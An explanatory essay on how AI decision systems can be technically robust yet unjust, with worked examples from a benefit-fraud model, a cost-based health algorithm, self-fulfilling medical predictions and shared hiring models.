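# Technical robustness and normative soundness in AI system development

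## What do technical robustness and normative soundness mean, and how can they come apart?

Technical robustness is an artificial intelligence (AI) system's capacity to keep performing its specified task accurately and reliably when inputs, conditions or adversaries change. Normative soundness is the degree to which the system's aim, its effects on people and the way its owners decided on it are ethically justified. Engineers can measure much of a system's robustness, but judging its normative soundness takes both measurement and argument about what people owe each other. Both qualities matter most where AI systems help decide who gets a job, a loan, medical care or public money.

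Suppose a city pays a housing benefit to residents on low incomes. It receives more applications than its staff can check, so it uses a model that flags some for investigation and lets the rest through. An investigation delays payment for weeks, so wrongly flagging an eligible person does them real harm. Amsterdam and other cities have tried to build models like this.

### Counting the errors

Developers train such a model on past cases, each with a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. In this city, the label is whether an investigator found the applicant ineligible. This label is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly. The city wants to know who was actually ineligible, but it has only its investigators' findings, which depend on whom they investigated and how thoroughly. "Proxy" can also mean a stand-in for a protected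 trait such as ethnicity. For example, a model that uses postal codes can end up sorting people by ethnicity even though no one gave it that information.

Suppose, for now, that the city somehow knows everyone's true eligibility. Here is how the model does on 1,000 applicants from two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Flagged and ineligible | 60 | 180 |
| Flagged but eligible | 40 | 120 |
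| Not flagged but ineligible | 40 | 20 |
| Not flagged and eligible | 360 | 180 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome in question. It is 20% in group A, where 100 of 500 applicants are ineligible, and 40% in group B. The model gets 780 of the 1,000 cases right, so its accuracy is 78%.

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Suppose the model gives every flagged applicant a 60% chance of being ineligible and everyone else a 10% chance. In group A, 60 of the 100 flagged applicants are ineligible, and in group B, 180 of the 300 are, so the rate is 60% in both. Among unflagged applicants, 10% are ineligible in each group. The model is therefore calibrated within each group, and a flag indicates the same chance of ineligibility in both.

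The false positive rate, which is the percentage of eligible applicants who are wrongly flagged, gives a different result. It is 10% in group A (40 of 400) and 40% in group B (120 of 300), so an eligible person in group B is four times as likely to face a needless investigation. The false positive share counts the same mistakes as a percentage of the whole group, eligible or not, and is 8% for group A and 24% for group B. It measures the burden on a community rather than the risk to an eligible individual, and equal rates do not guarantee equal shares. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of eligible people in each group, the share would be 8% in group A and 6% in group B, so group A would bear the larger burden.

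### What robustness covers

Software engineers had a notion of robustness, separate from reliability, long before machine learning. *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) reproduces one older definition, the ability of software "to react appropriately to abnormal conditions." AI researchers have kept the idea but changed the list of abnormal conditions. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines robustness as stable performance under small disturbances to the input, deliberate attack and distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use.

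All of these can happen to the benefit model. Distribution shift occurs when a factory closes and thousands of first-time claimants apply, with files unlike any in the training data. Paid advisers carry out a mild attack when they work out which answers avoid a flag and coach their clients to give them. Reliability failures are harder to notice, such as when the same application gets a flag on Monday and none on Tuesday.

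What happens after a model fails also matters. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for AI auditors, separates "performs correctly" from "fails safely" because auditors need different methods for each. A model that processes benefit claims may fail often but do little damage if it hands doubtful files back to staff.

### What soundness covers

Normative soundness depends first on the aim. An accuracy of 78% at finding ineligible applicants doesn't show whether the city should be looking for them at all, rather than, for example, for eligible people who never applied. Normative soundness also depends on how benefits and errors are distributed, which the table shows in part, and on the process: who decided, whether applicants can learn the criteria, and whether they can object to a decision and get it changed.

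*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026), a conceptual paper with no system or data, distinguishes the legitimacy of an outcome, of a procedure and of the structure that decides who sets a system's objectives. These can diverge. Ahn gives the example of a hiring model that recommends the same proportion of candidates from every group. Its outcomes look even, but rejected applicants may have no way to correct a mistake, and the developers may have excluded people with disabilities from developing the model. A transparent and courteous procedure can also keep producing bad results for one group for years.

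A harder problem is that people can suffer an injustice without anyone having wronged them. The philosopher Iris Marion Young called this structural injustice. Himmelreich and Lim's *AI and Structural Injustice* retells her invented case of Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her home when a developer buys the building. She cannot afford anything near her work, so she finds a flat 45 minutes away and spends her savings on a car for the commute. The new landlord then asks for three months' rent in advance, which she no longer has, and she and her children face homelessness. The landlords and the developer may all have behaved lawfully and even kindly. The result comes from the structure they acted within: the housing market, the customs about deposits, and the distance between cheap homes and jobs.

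Suppose Sandy applies for the housing benefit. Her file shows an emptied savings account, a recent car purchase and an upcoming change of address. If past investigators treated these as warning signs, the model will have learned the pattern and will flag her. Himmelreich and Lim point out that such small disadvantages add up. They also see a difficulty for any rule requiring decision-makers to treat like cases alike. In an unjust society, they argue, it is hard to tell which cases are alike, because no one can say which differences between people would have existed in a just one.

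Himmelreich and Lim concede that structural injustice is hard to define, and that skeptics think it doesn't specify enough causal mechanisms. A structural explanation also can't show that a difference is unjust without a theory of justice, and people disagree about those theories. Still, the idea changes how one reads the table. If we no longer assume that the city knows who is truly ineligible, the 40% base rate in group B might reflect a real difference, perhaps because people with irregular hours find the income form harder to fill in correctly. The same counts could also result from years in which the city investigated group B more often and so found more cases.

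Researchers call the underlying issue construct validity, meaning whether a measurement captures the concept it is said to capture. An American health-care algorithm lacked it because it used medical spending as a proxy for medical need. The Eticas taxonomy lists construct validity under reliability, separately from the accuracy of outputs. But it doesn't fit neatly under either technical robustness or normative soundness, because choosing a label looks like a technical step, yet developers who do so also decide what "ineligible" or "in need" will mean.

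### Four versions of the same model

In a version that is both robust and sound, the city agrees with claimants' organizations on what the model is for. The city counts wrong flags by group and changes the design until it can defend the result. Everyone the model flags gets a reason and a quick appeal, and engineers retest the model whenever the form or the caseload changes.

A system can be technically robust without being normatively sound. For example, a model might be as accurate in December as it was in January, and paid advisers might be unable to manipulate it, yet it might wrongly flag 40% of the eligible people in group B, who have nobody to complain to. Nothing has malfunctioned, so an engineer who ran only the usual tests would pass it.

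The opposite case is a city that did all the consulting and then changed its form to ask for monthly instead of weekly income. The software still treats the figures as weekly, so half the applicants appear to earn too much to qualify. The aim is as defensible as before and applicants can still appeal, but the appeals office has a backlog of several months and eligible families are going without money. The technical failure has become a normative one too. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes a similar relation between robustness and safety, in which robustness is often necessary for safety but not sufficient.

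A fourth city trained its model on old investigations from one neighborhood, to meet a savings target that no official ever defended in public. The model's accuracy collapsed when rents rose. This model is neither technically robust nor normatively sound. Repairing its accuracy would make it robust but still unsound, like the second version.

### Where the pairing comes from

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a 52-member panel set up by the European Commission, brought the two qualities into European policy as a pair. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) gave trustworthy AI two components. Such AI should have an "ethical purpose," meaning respect for fundamental rights, regulation and core values, and it should be technically robust and reliable. The group included robustness because it reasoned that people with good intentions can still do harm if they lack technical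 mastery.

After more than 500 comments, the group presented its final version on April 8, 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a trustworthy system is lawful, ethical and robust. The group had separated lawfulness from ethics and widened "robust" to cover the system's social environment as well as its engineering. Technical robustness in the narrower sense became one of seven requirements, along with human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. PANELFIT, a guide that connects the requirements to EU data-protection law, divides technical robustness into resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, and reliability with reproducibility. The guidelines were voluntary, and binding rules came later with the EU AI Act.

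The AI Standards Hub's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* summary describes each of the three components as necessary but not sufficient. If they come into tension, "society should endeavour to align them," but this statement does not explain how. The 2018 draft was more specific, warning that identifying and correcting bias might conflict with protecting privacy, and it asked developers to document such trade-offs.

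Machine learning researchers have since drawn a similar distinction in their own terms. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, ask what people mean when they call an AI system "aligned" and find several incompatible answers, including task reliability, social judiciousness and the avoidance of AI takeover. A system is task-reliable if it does what its developers want it to do. It lacks social judiciousness if its outputs, in the settings where people use it, create, perpetuate or exacerbate undesirable social trends. Developers can measure task reliability locally, against their own intentions. Social judiciousness concerns a sociotechnical system, which includes the technology and the people, rules and institutions around it, and is judged against a standard other than the developers' intentions. A recommender system that maximizes clicks while making its users addicted or polarized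 is task-reliable but lacks social judiciousness.

Researchers have paid less attention to normative soundness than to technical robustness. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found far less work on which values a system should follow than on how to make it follow them. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on language technology, all concerned with socially desirable behavior. When annotators tried to record what a system should do according to each paper, the most common entry was "underspecified."

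### Three things people call a trade-off

*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) urged the field to study the tensions that arise when people put principles into practice. People usually call these tensions trade-offs, a word that covers at least three different situations.

A mathematical limit can prevent a model from meeting two fairness criteria at once. A fairness criterion is a statistical condition that a system's results for different groups must meet. One criterion requires that flagged people be equally likely to be ineligible in both groups, and that the same hold for unflagged people. Another requires that both groups have the same false positive rate. The benefit model meets the first and fails the second because group B's higher base rate of ineligibility forces its false positive rate up. Group B has 200 ineligible applicants.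 For 60% of flagged people and 10% of the others to be ineligible, the model has to flag exactly 300 people in group B, and 120 of those flags (40%) will be wrong.

The city could try a fairness correction, which is any change to data, training, thresholds or prompts meant to make a system meet a fairness criterion. Suppose it cancels three in four of group B's flags at random. The false positive rate in group B drops to 10%, level with group A. But 36% of the people the model lets through in group B are then ineligible, against 10% in group A, and accuracy in group B falls from 72% to 63%. A better correction would lose less accuracy, but none can satisfy both criteria while the base rates differ and some flags are wrong.

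"Trade-off" can also mean competition for time and money. A team with six months left can spend them on simulated attacks or on interviews with claimants, but doing more of one means doing less of the other. A larger budget or a later deadline would end this conflict, because it isn't mathematically necessary.

The two qualities can also be merely independent, meaning that having one does not give a system the other. The city that tested only accuracy ended up with an accurate but unjust model, and it may never have counted the wrong flags by group. In that case, a fairer model could have been available with little or no loss of accuracy, even though a newspaper might well report that the city had traded justice for accuracy.

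Jha and colleagues draw a similar distinction between ideals that are merely different, like "red" and "square," and ideals that exclude each other, like "red all over" and "green all over." They hold that the aims of alignment research sometimes exclude each other, but grant that some measures, such as filtering training data, can serve several aims with little loss of performance. Their recommender example shows that reliability and social judiciousness are different. The two also conflict in that example only if a less polarizing feed would have to lose clicks, and they offer no measurements of this.

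## How can an accurate system be unjust?

An accurate model can lead to injustice in at least two ways. Its developers may have trained it on an outcome that is a poor proxy for the one people care about, as happened with an algorithm that hospitals across the United States used to allocate extra care. Or the people who use the model may cause the bad outcomes it predicts, and the harm they do can make the model look more accurate.

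### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complicated health problems dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to help choose whom to enroll. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) analyzes one of the most widely used of these tools. Outside researchers can usually see only a commercial algorithm's outputs, but this team also had its inputs, the label it was trained to predict, and records of what happened to the patients afterward.

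The sample came from the primary care patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. It included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. Each patient received a risk score every year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their score was above the 97th percentile, and it asked primary care doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

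The algorithm calculated the score from the previous year's insurance claims, which covered age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. Its developers left race out and chose the patient's total medical spending in the following year as the label.

Judged against its cost label, the algorithm was fair to Black and White patients because it was roughly calibrated for each group. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

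The researchers then checked the scores against the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

The algorithm could predict cost accurately and still misjudge illness because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Any model that predicts spending correctly will reproduce this difference. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and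 colleagues suggest other causes, including poor transportation, job and child care demands that make appointments hard to keep, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and Black patients' distrust of the health system. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap in health. They repeatedly replaced a White patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Black patients' share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

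Black patients were sicker on average than White patients, with 1.9 active chronic illnesses against 1.2, and selecting patients by illness would have included many more Black patients. An auditor who compared only selection rates might have missed the problem and concluded that the algorithm favored Black patients, because they made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of the automatically identified group.

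### What the better label would have cost

Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide that grew out of this research, calls the problem label choice bias. It is a mismatch between the ideal target, which the algorithm should predict, and the biased proxy that it actually predicts. The playbook reports that label choice bias is far more common than bias from training data with too few members of some group, although many people assume that such data is the main source of biased algorithms.

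Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the label mattered by training three new models on the hospital's data. They used the same method and again left out race, but gave each model a different label: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospitalizations), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

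| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubles the Black share of the group. It also lowers the group's share of all costs from 16.5% to 12.1%, so a hospital that wanted only to find its most expensive patients would be about a quarter less successful.

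But it's not clear that a hospital running this program should want that. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management doesn't reduce spending overall, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. It works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in the hospital, so avoidable costs are a better measure of what it could save. On that measure, the chronic-conditions model does almost as well as the total-cost model (18.2% against 18.7%, each with a standard error of 0.3 points). The avoidable-cost model does better than both, and its top group is 21% Black. Even a hospital that cared only about saving money through the program would have had a reason to drop the total-cost label.

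The best of the three models still falls well short of the 46.5% in the simulation. One likely reason is that the simulation ranked patients by how sick they turned out to be, whereas a real model has to predict this a year ahead.

### Doctors and the manufacturer

The algorithm didn't make the final decision for most patients. Doctors saw the scores alongside information from patients' records, and could have noticed that some patients were sicker than their scores suggested. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of risk scores, keeping each band's enrollment rate the same. They conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the hospital had chosen the patients with the worst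 predicted health, 29.2% of those enrolled would have been Black.

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. By the company's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the data, inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The change required no new fairness technique, but it did require enough knowledge of health care to question whether spending was a good measure of need.

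### Better labels can also be biased

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that developers who have no better label to switch to may still be able to improve a model by giving it less information. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. Police there catch a larger share of offenses, so the same arrest record suggests that this person has committed fewer of them. A model that uses neighborhood as an input will correctly predict that this person is more likely to be arrested again, but anyone who reads the score as a prediction of crime will wrongly conclude that this person is more likely to offend. Removing neighborhood makes the model worse at predicting arrests, but better at predicting crime if where people live has little effect on whether they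 offend.

More generally, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise leaving out an input if, after accounting for the model's other inputs, its correlation with the proxy has the opposite sign from its correlation with the true outcome. They tried this on synthetic hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. Their models still predicted cost, but one used only current health and ignored past spending and demographics. For every program size they examined, this simpler model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. However, developers usually can't measure the true outcome, so they have to make assumptions about how each input relates to it. In the arrest example, this requires knowing how the police work.

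Replacing costs with diagnoses doesn't remove the problem either, because a diagnosis enters the record only if the patient sees a doctor and the doctor recognizes the disease. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) measured how often disease goes unrecorded among 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a British research project that tested everyone's blood at enrollment, whether or not a doctor saw a need. Of the participants whose results were in the diabetes range, 19% had no record of diabetes. For anemia, the figure was 62%.

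Jeong and colleagues then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should get a test. Some models learned from recorded diagnoses and others from the blood results. When each model could select 10% of people, those trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer cases of diabetes-range blood sugar, 23% fewer of reduced kidney function and 29% fewer of anemia. (These results come from one type of model, gradient boosting, and a simpler type gave similar results for diabetes and anemia.)

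For diabetes, the whole difference came from non-white participants. The model trained on diagnoses found 32% of their unrecorded cases, and the model trained on blood results found 89%. But the second model selected 74% of non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing, and only about 3% of those it selected had results in the diabetes range. Part of the difference may come from the blood test, which can give higher readings in South Asian and Black people than in others with the same blood sugar. The records are also not always biased in the expected direction. Doctors recorded anemia more often in non-white and poorer participants than in others, even after the researchers adjusted for severity.

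This complicates the hospital study, which also counted chronic conditions from diagnosis codes. If doctors there missed disease in Black patients, the true gap was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. The blood tests support the main finding, but they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered them. Illness is a much better label than spending for this purpose, but the records still measure it imperfectly.

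Evaluating models on how well they predict later diagnoses can also lead developers to choose the wrong one. Jeong and colleagues compared four anemia models that differed only in their training labels. The model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people who already had anemia-range blood results.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

Even a perfect measure of illness would not show which patients a program would help most. The hospitals in the cost study assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most, which let them ask about patients' future health instead of the effects of care. If an assumption like this is false, a model can correctly predict the outcome that matters to patients and still lead doctors to treat the wrong people.

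*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer center. The center gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, but the side effects are serious and experts advise treating fewer people, so it decides to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing, and it correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner. The center therefore stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the center is now withholding treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

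To see why the usual checks can miss this, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors, 100 have fast-growing tumors, and radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing ones. When everyone is treated, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumors and 50% of those with fast-growing tumors survive for six months. Without treatment, survival among patients with fast-growing tumors falls to 30%.

| | Slow-growing: survived | Slow-growing: died | Fast-growing: survived | Fast-growing: died |
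|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model (all treated) | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| After the model (only slow-growing treated) | 70 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

Medical researchers often judge a model by its AUC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve." For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor was given a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the model ranks every such pair correctly.

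Before the center uses the model, 120 patients survive and 80 die, which makes 9,600 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died. The model ranks a pair correctly if the survivor had a slow-growing tumor and the patient who died had a fast-growing one, which is true of 70 × 50 = 3,500 pairs. In another 4,600 pairs, both patients had the same kind of tumor, so the model gives them the same score and each pair counts as half. The AUC is (3,500 + 2,300) / 9,600, or about 0.60.

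After treatment is withdrawn, there are 100 survivors and 100 deaths, which make 10,000 pairs. The model ranks 70 × 70 = 4,900 of them correctly and ties on 4,200, which count as half, so the AUC is (4,900 + 2,100) / 10,000 = 0.70. The AUC has improved even though twenty more people have died, because withdrawing treatment widened the gap in survival between the groups and so made survivors easier to tell apart from those who died.

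Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a formula in the appendix to the paper's 2023 preprint that leads to the same result. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here, sensitivity is the share of survivors whom the model placed in the group with the better outlook, and specificity is the share of deaths that occurred in the other group. Before the change, these are 70/120 and 50/80, which average about 0.60. Afterward, both are 70/100, so the AUC is 0.70.

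### When this happens

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a hospital that treats patients when a model's predicted probability of some outcome is above a threshold. The outcome can be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack. They call the model and threshold together self-fulfilling if the AUC is at least as high after the hospital starts using them as it was before. They call the model harmful for a group if that group's outcomes become worse than under the old treatment policy.

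A model can harm patients while its AUC goes up. This has been proved for a simple case in which the model divides patients into two groups, and a hospital that used to treat either everyone or no one now treats only one group. The mix of patients stays the same. Here, the new policy harms a group if it takes away a treatment that was helping them or gives them one that makes them worse. If the hospital used to treat everyone and now reserves a beneficial treatment for patients with a good outlook, the policy harms the other patients and the AUC goes up. This doesn't depend on how accurate the model was on the old records, so testing it more thoroughly on those records would not reveal the problem.

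A model can also score worse because it helps patients. Suppose a clinic has two equally large groups of untreated patients, one with a 30% risk of a heart attack and the other with a 10% risk. It then uses a model to identify the high-risk group and gives them a preventive drug, which lowers their risk to 15%. The model's AUC drops from about 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer together. An administrator who looked only at the AUC might withdraw a model that was preventing heart attacks.

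Checking calibration is useful, but a model can fail the check because it benefited patients. In the cancer example, the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 30% survived, so a calibration check would show that something had changed. But the successful heart attack model would also fail, since it predicted a 30% risk for a group that ended up with 15%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model stays calibrated only if using it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only for people whom the treatment doesn't affect, so a model that passes the check both before and after its introduction hasn't changed patients' outcomes.

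Retraining could make things worse. If the cancer center retrained its model on the new records, the model would predict a 30% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumors. Its predictions would be calibrated again, and the center would have even more reason to withhold treatment.

Real hospitals treat patients in more varied ways than this theory allows. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work. They tested their simple case with simulated data and found that harmful self-fulfilling models can arise without unusually large treatment effects. In some simulations, the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations don't show how often such models arise in practice, but doctors do sometimes use predictions in the way that creates the risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients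 with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

Intensive care could have the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical model used to decide who is eligible for ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival, and these might include people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Once the hospital excludes them, their survival may get worse. If the technology later improves enough to save them, the hospital's records won't show it, because nobody in that group receives the treatment.

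These predictions also make it hard for doctors to learn from their mistakes. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) points out that this is true even when the prediction doesn't change the outcome. If a patient dies after doctors withdraw treatment, the death seems to confirm the prediction, whether or not the patient would have died anyway. As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Developers could also learn from cases in which doctors went ahead with treatment despite a prediction of a poor outcome, but only if some doctors continue to do so.

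The harm becomes a matter of justice between groups when the patients with a poor outlook belong to a group that the health system has already served badly. An accurate model will predict worse outcomes for that group because its past care was worse. If doctors respond by withholding an effective treatment, they add a new disadvantage to the old one, and the group's later outcomes will appear to justify the decision.

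Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that hospitals should judge such models by what happens to patients. The best test, in their view, is a cluster randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose some caregivers to have access to the model and compare their patients' average outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They also recommend models that estimate how each patient would do with and without the treatment. To build these, developers need either large randomized trials or observational data that include everything that affected both treatment and outcome.

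### "What it was designed to do"

One could object that the health-care algorithm did its job and so wasn't unjust. UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the product as Impact Pro, made this argument. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), the company said researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." It added that the product also uses more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in care that doctors can address.

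The company was right about the prediction, as Obermeyer and colleagues also found. They call the choice of label reasonable on its face, since the programs exist partly to reduce costs. The Society of Actuaries had compared ten of the most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. If an insurer had used the scores only to plan its budget, the gap in health at equal scores might have done no harm.

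But hospitals used the scores to decide who should get extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm's stated goal as predicting complex health needs, and it consistently underestimated those needs in Black patients. A hospital could reply that its real goal was to save money, but the avoidable-cost model would have served that goal better. The total-cost label fits well only if the aim is to find the patients who will cost the most. A hospital with that aim would have to explain why a healthier patient should get a nurse before a sicker one because the health system is likely to spend more on the healthier patient. The company's point about doctors is also weak, because doctors at the hospital in the study did little to change the racial makeup of the program.

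The objection is more persuasive about responsibility. A company that sells an accurate cost model may not control what its customers do with it, and a hospital may not know which label the developers chose. New York's regulators did not accept this as a defense. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports that the state's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth, calling the results unlawful "whether intentional or not" and telling the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it.

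If accuracy on its label were always enough to defend a system, designers could make any system look successful by choosing a label it predicts well. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) warns that testing a model against its own proxy can lead developers to approve one that predicts the wrong thing. It gives the example of a British welfare department that wanted to find fraud and used claims containing an inaccuracy as its proxy. This proxy included honest mistakes as well as deliberate fraud, as the label "ineligible" could in the housing benefit model.

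Coston proposes a statistical test that compares how well a model predicts acceptable outcomes with how well it predicts an outcome it should not predict. The second outcome can be a trait such as race, or something other than the intended target. In a university admissions example, the test supported the claim that a model was predicting success rather than gender, but it could not support the same claim about race. For the health-care algorithm, an evaluator could have asked whether the scores predicted illness better than they predicted spending. But someone must first decide that the program is meant to address illness, and must have a measure of it.

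## How does a reliable system spread past bias further than people did?

A prejudiced caseworker affects only the applicants whose files they handle, and a fairer colleague may handle the next file. A model treats every file the same way, which is part of what makes it reliable but also means that any bias in it affects everyone. The bias can spread further when many organizations use similar models, when a model's decisions produce the data for its next version, and when officials and applicants find the results hard to dispute.

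### One rule for everyone

Suppose the city's caseworkers used to investigate 60% of the housing-benefit applicants who had recently bought a car, because some caseworkers found this suspicious and others didn't. The city then trains a model to copy their decisions and flags everyone who scores above 50%. The model correctly gives each of these applicants a 60% chance of investigation, so the city now investigates all of them. The model has copied the old pattern accurately, but the cutoff has raised the investigation rate from 60% to 100%. If the caseworkers had investigated only 40% of these applicants, the same cutoff would have lowered the rate to zero.

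Human employers differ a good deal in whom they discriminate against and how much. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies, randomly varying the names and other signals of who the applicant was. The companies contacted 24% of the applicants, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favored men and others favored women. A graduation date that implied an age over 40 lowered the chance of contact by 0.6 points on average, and this gap also varied among companies. An applicant who faced prejudice at one company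 could reasonably hope for better treatment at another.

### When employers share a model

Suppose five employers each reject 30% of applicants. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Out of 10,000 people who apply to all five, about 24 are rejected everywhere. If the employers all use one model with the same cutoff, 3,000 are rejected everywhere. Each employer still rejects 30% of applicants, so an auditor who checked them one at a time would see no difference. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, so their errors coincide.

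Most real labor markets fall between these extremes. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied one in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Most employers had their own models, although 42 models served positions at more than one company. But applicants played largely the same games for every position, and pymetrics reused their results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone at several employers.

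Among people who applied to ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than the researchers would expect from independent decisions with each position's rejection rate unchanged. They also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. Each applicant got recommendations from at least 52. But when the researchers simulated people applying to a realistic range of jobs, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

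When Bommasani and colleagues ran the same test on the data from Kline's experiment, the rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may be distinctive to centralized screening by algorithm. However, Kline and colleagues had designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even human recruiters working separately would tend to reject some of the same people. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor.

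### Ten language models with a similar bias

Employers can also end up with similar decisions when they buy from different companies. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten large language models from ten developers. It compared each base model, which continues text, with the version produced by post-training, the later training that turns it into an assistant.

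For each of 76 occupations, the researchers created ten vacancies, each with two fictitious candidates. They made eight versions of one candidate by changing only the name and graduation year, to suggest someone Black or white, male or female, and under 35 or over 45. Each of the ten models chose between the two candidates 20 times per version. The researchers counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine models chose that candidate less than half the time. If the models had chosen at random and independently, this would have happened to about 0.2% of candidates.

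| Share of candidates excluded | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Least excluded demographic group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Most excluded demographic group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

Most of the overall increase comes from the models paying closer attention to qualifications, not from prejudice. After post-training, they responded more to how well a candidate's skills, degree and past job titles matched the vacancy, so they agreed more often about who was better. It isn't unjust in itself for nine models to reject the weaker of two candidates. The differences between groups are harder to defend, because the researchers changed only names and dates. The gap between the most and least excluded groups grew from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, though it shrank in relative terms, with the most excluded group's rate going from almost three times that of the least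 excluded group to less than twice.

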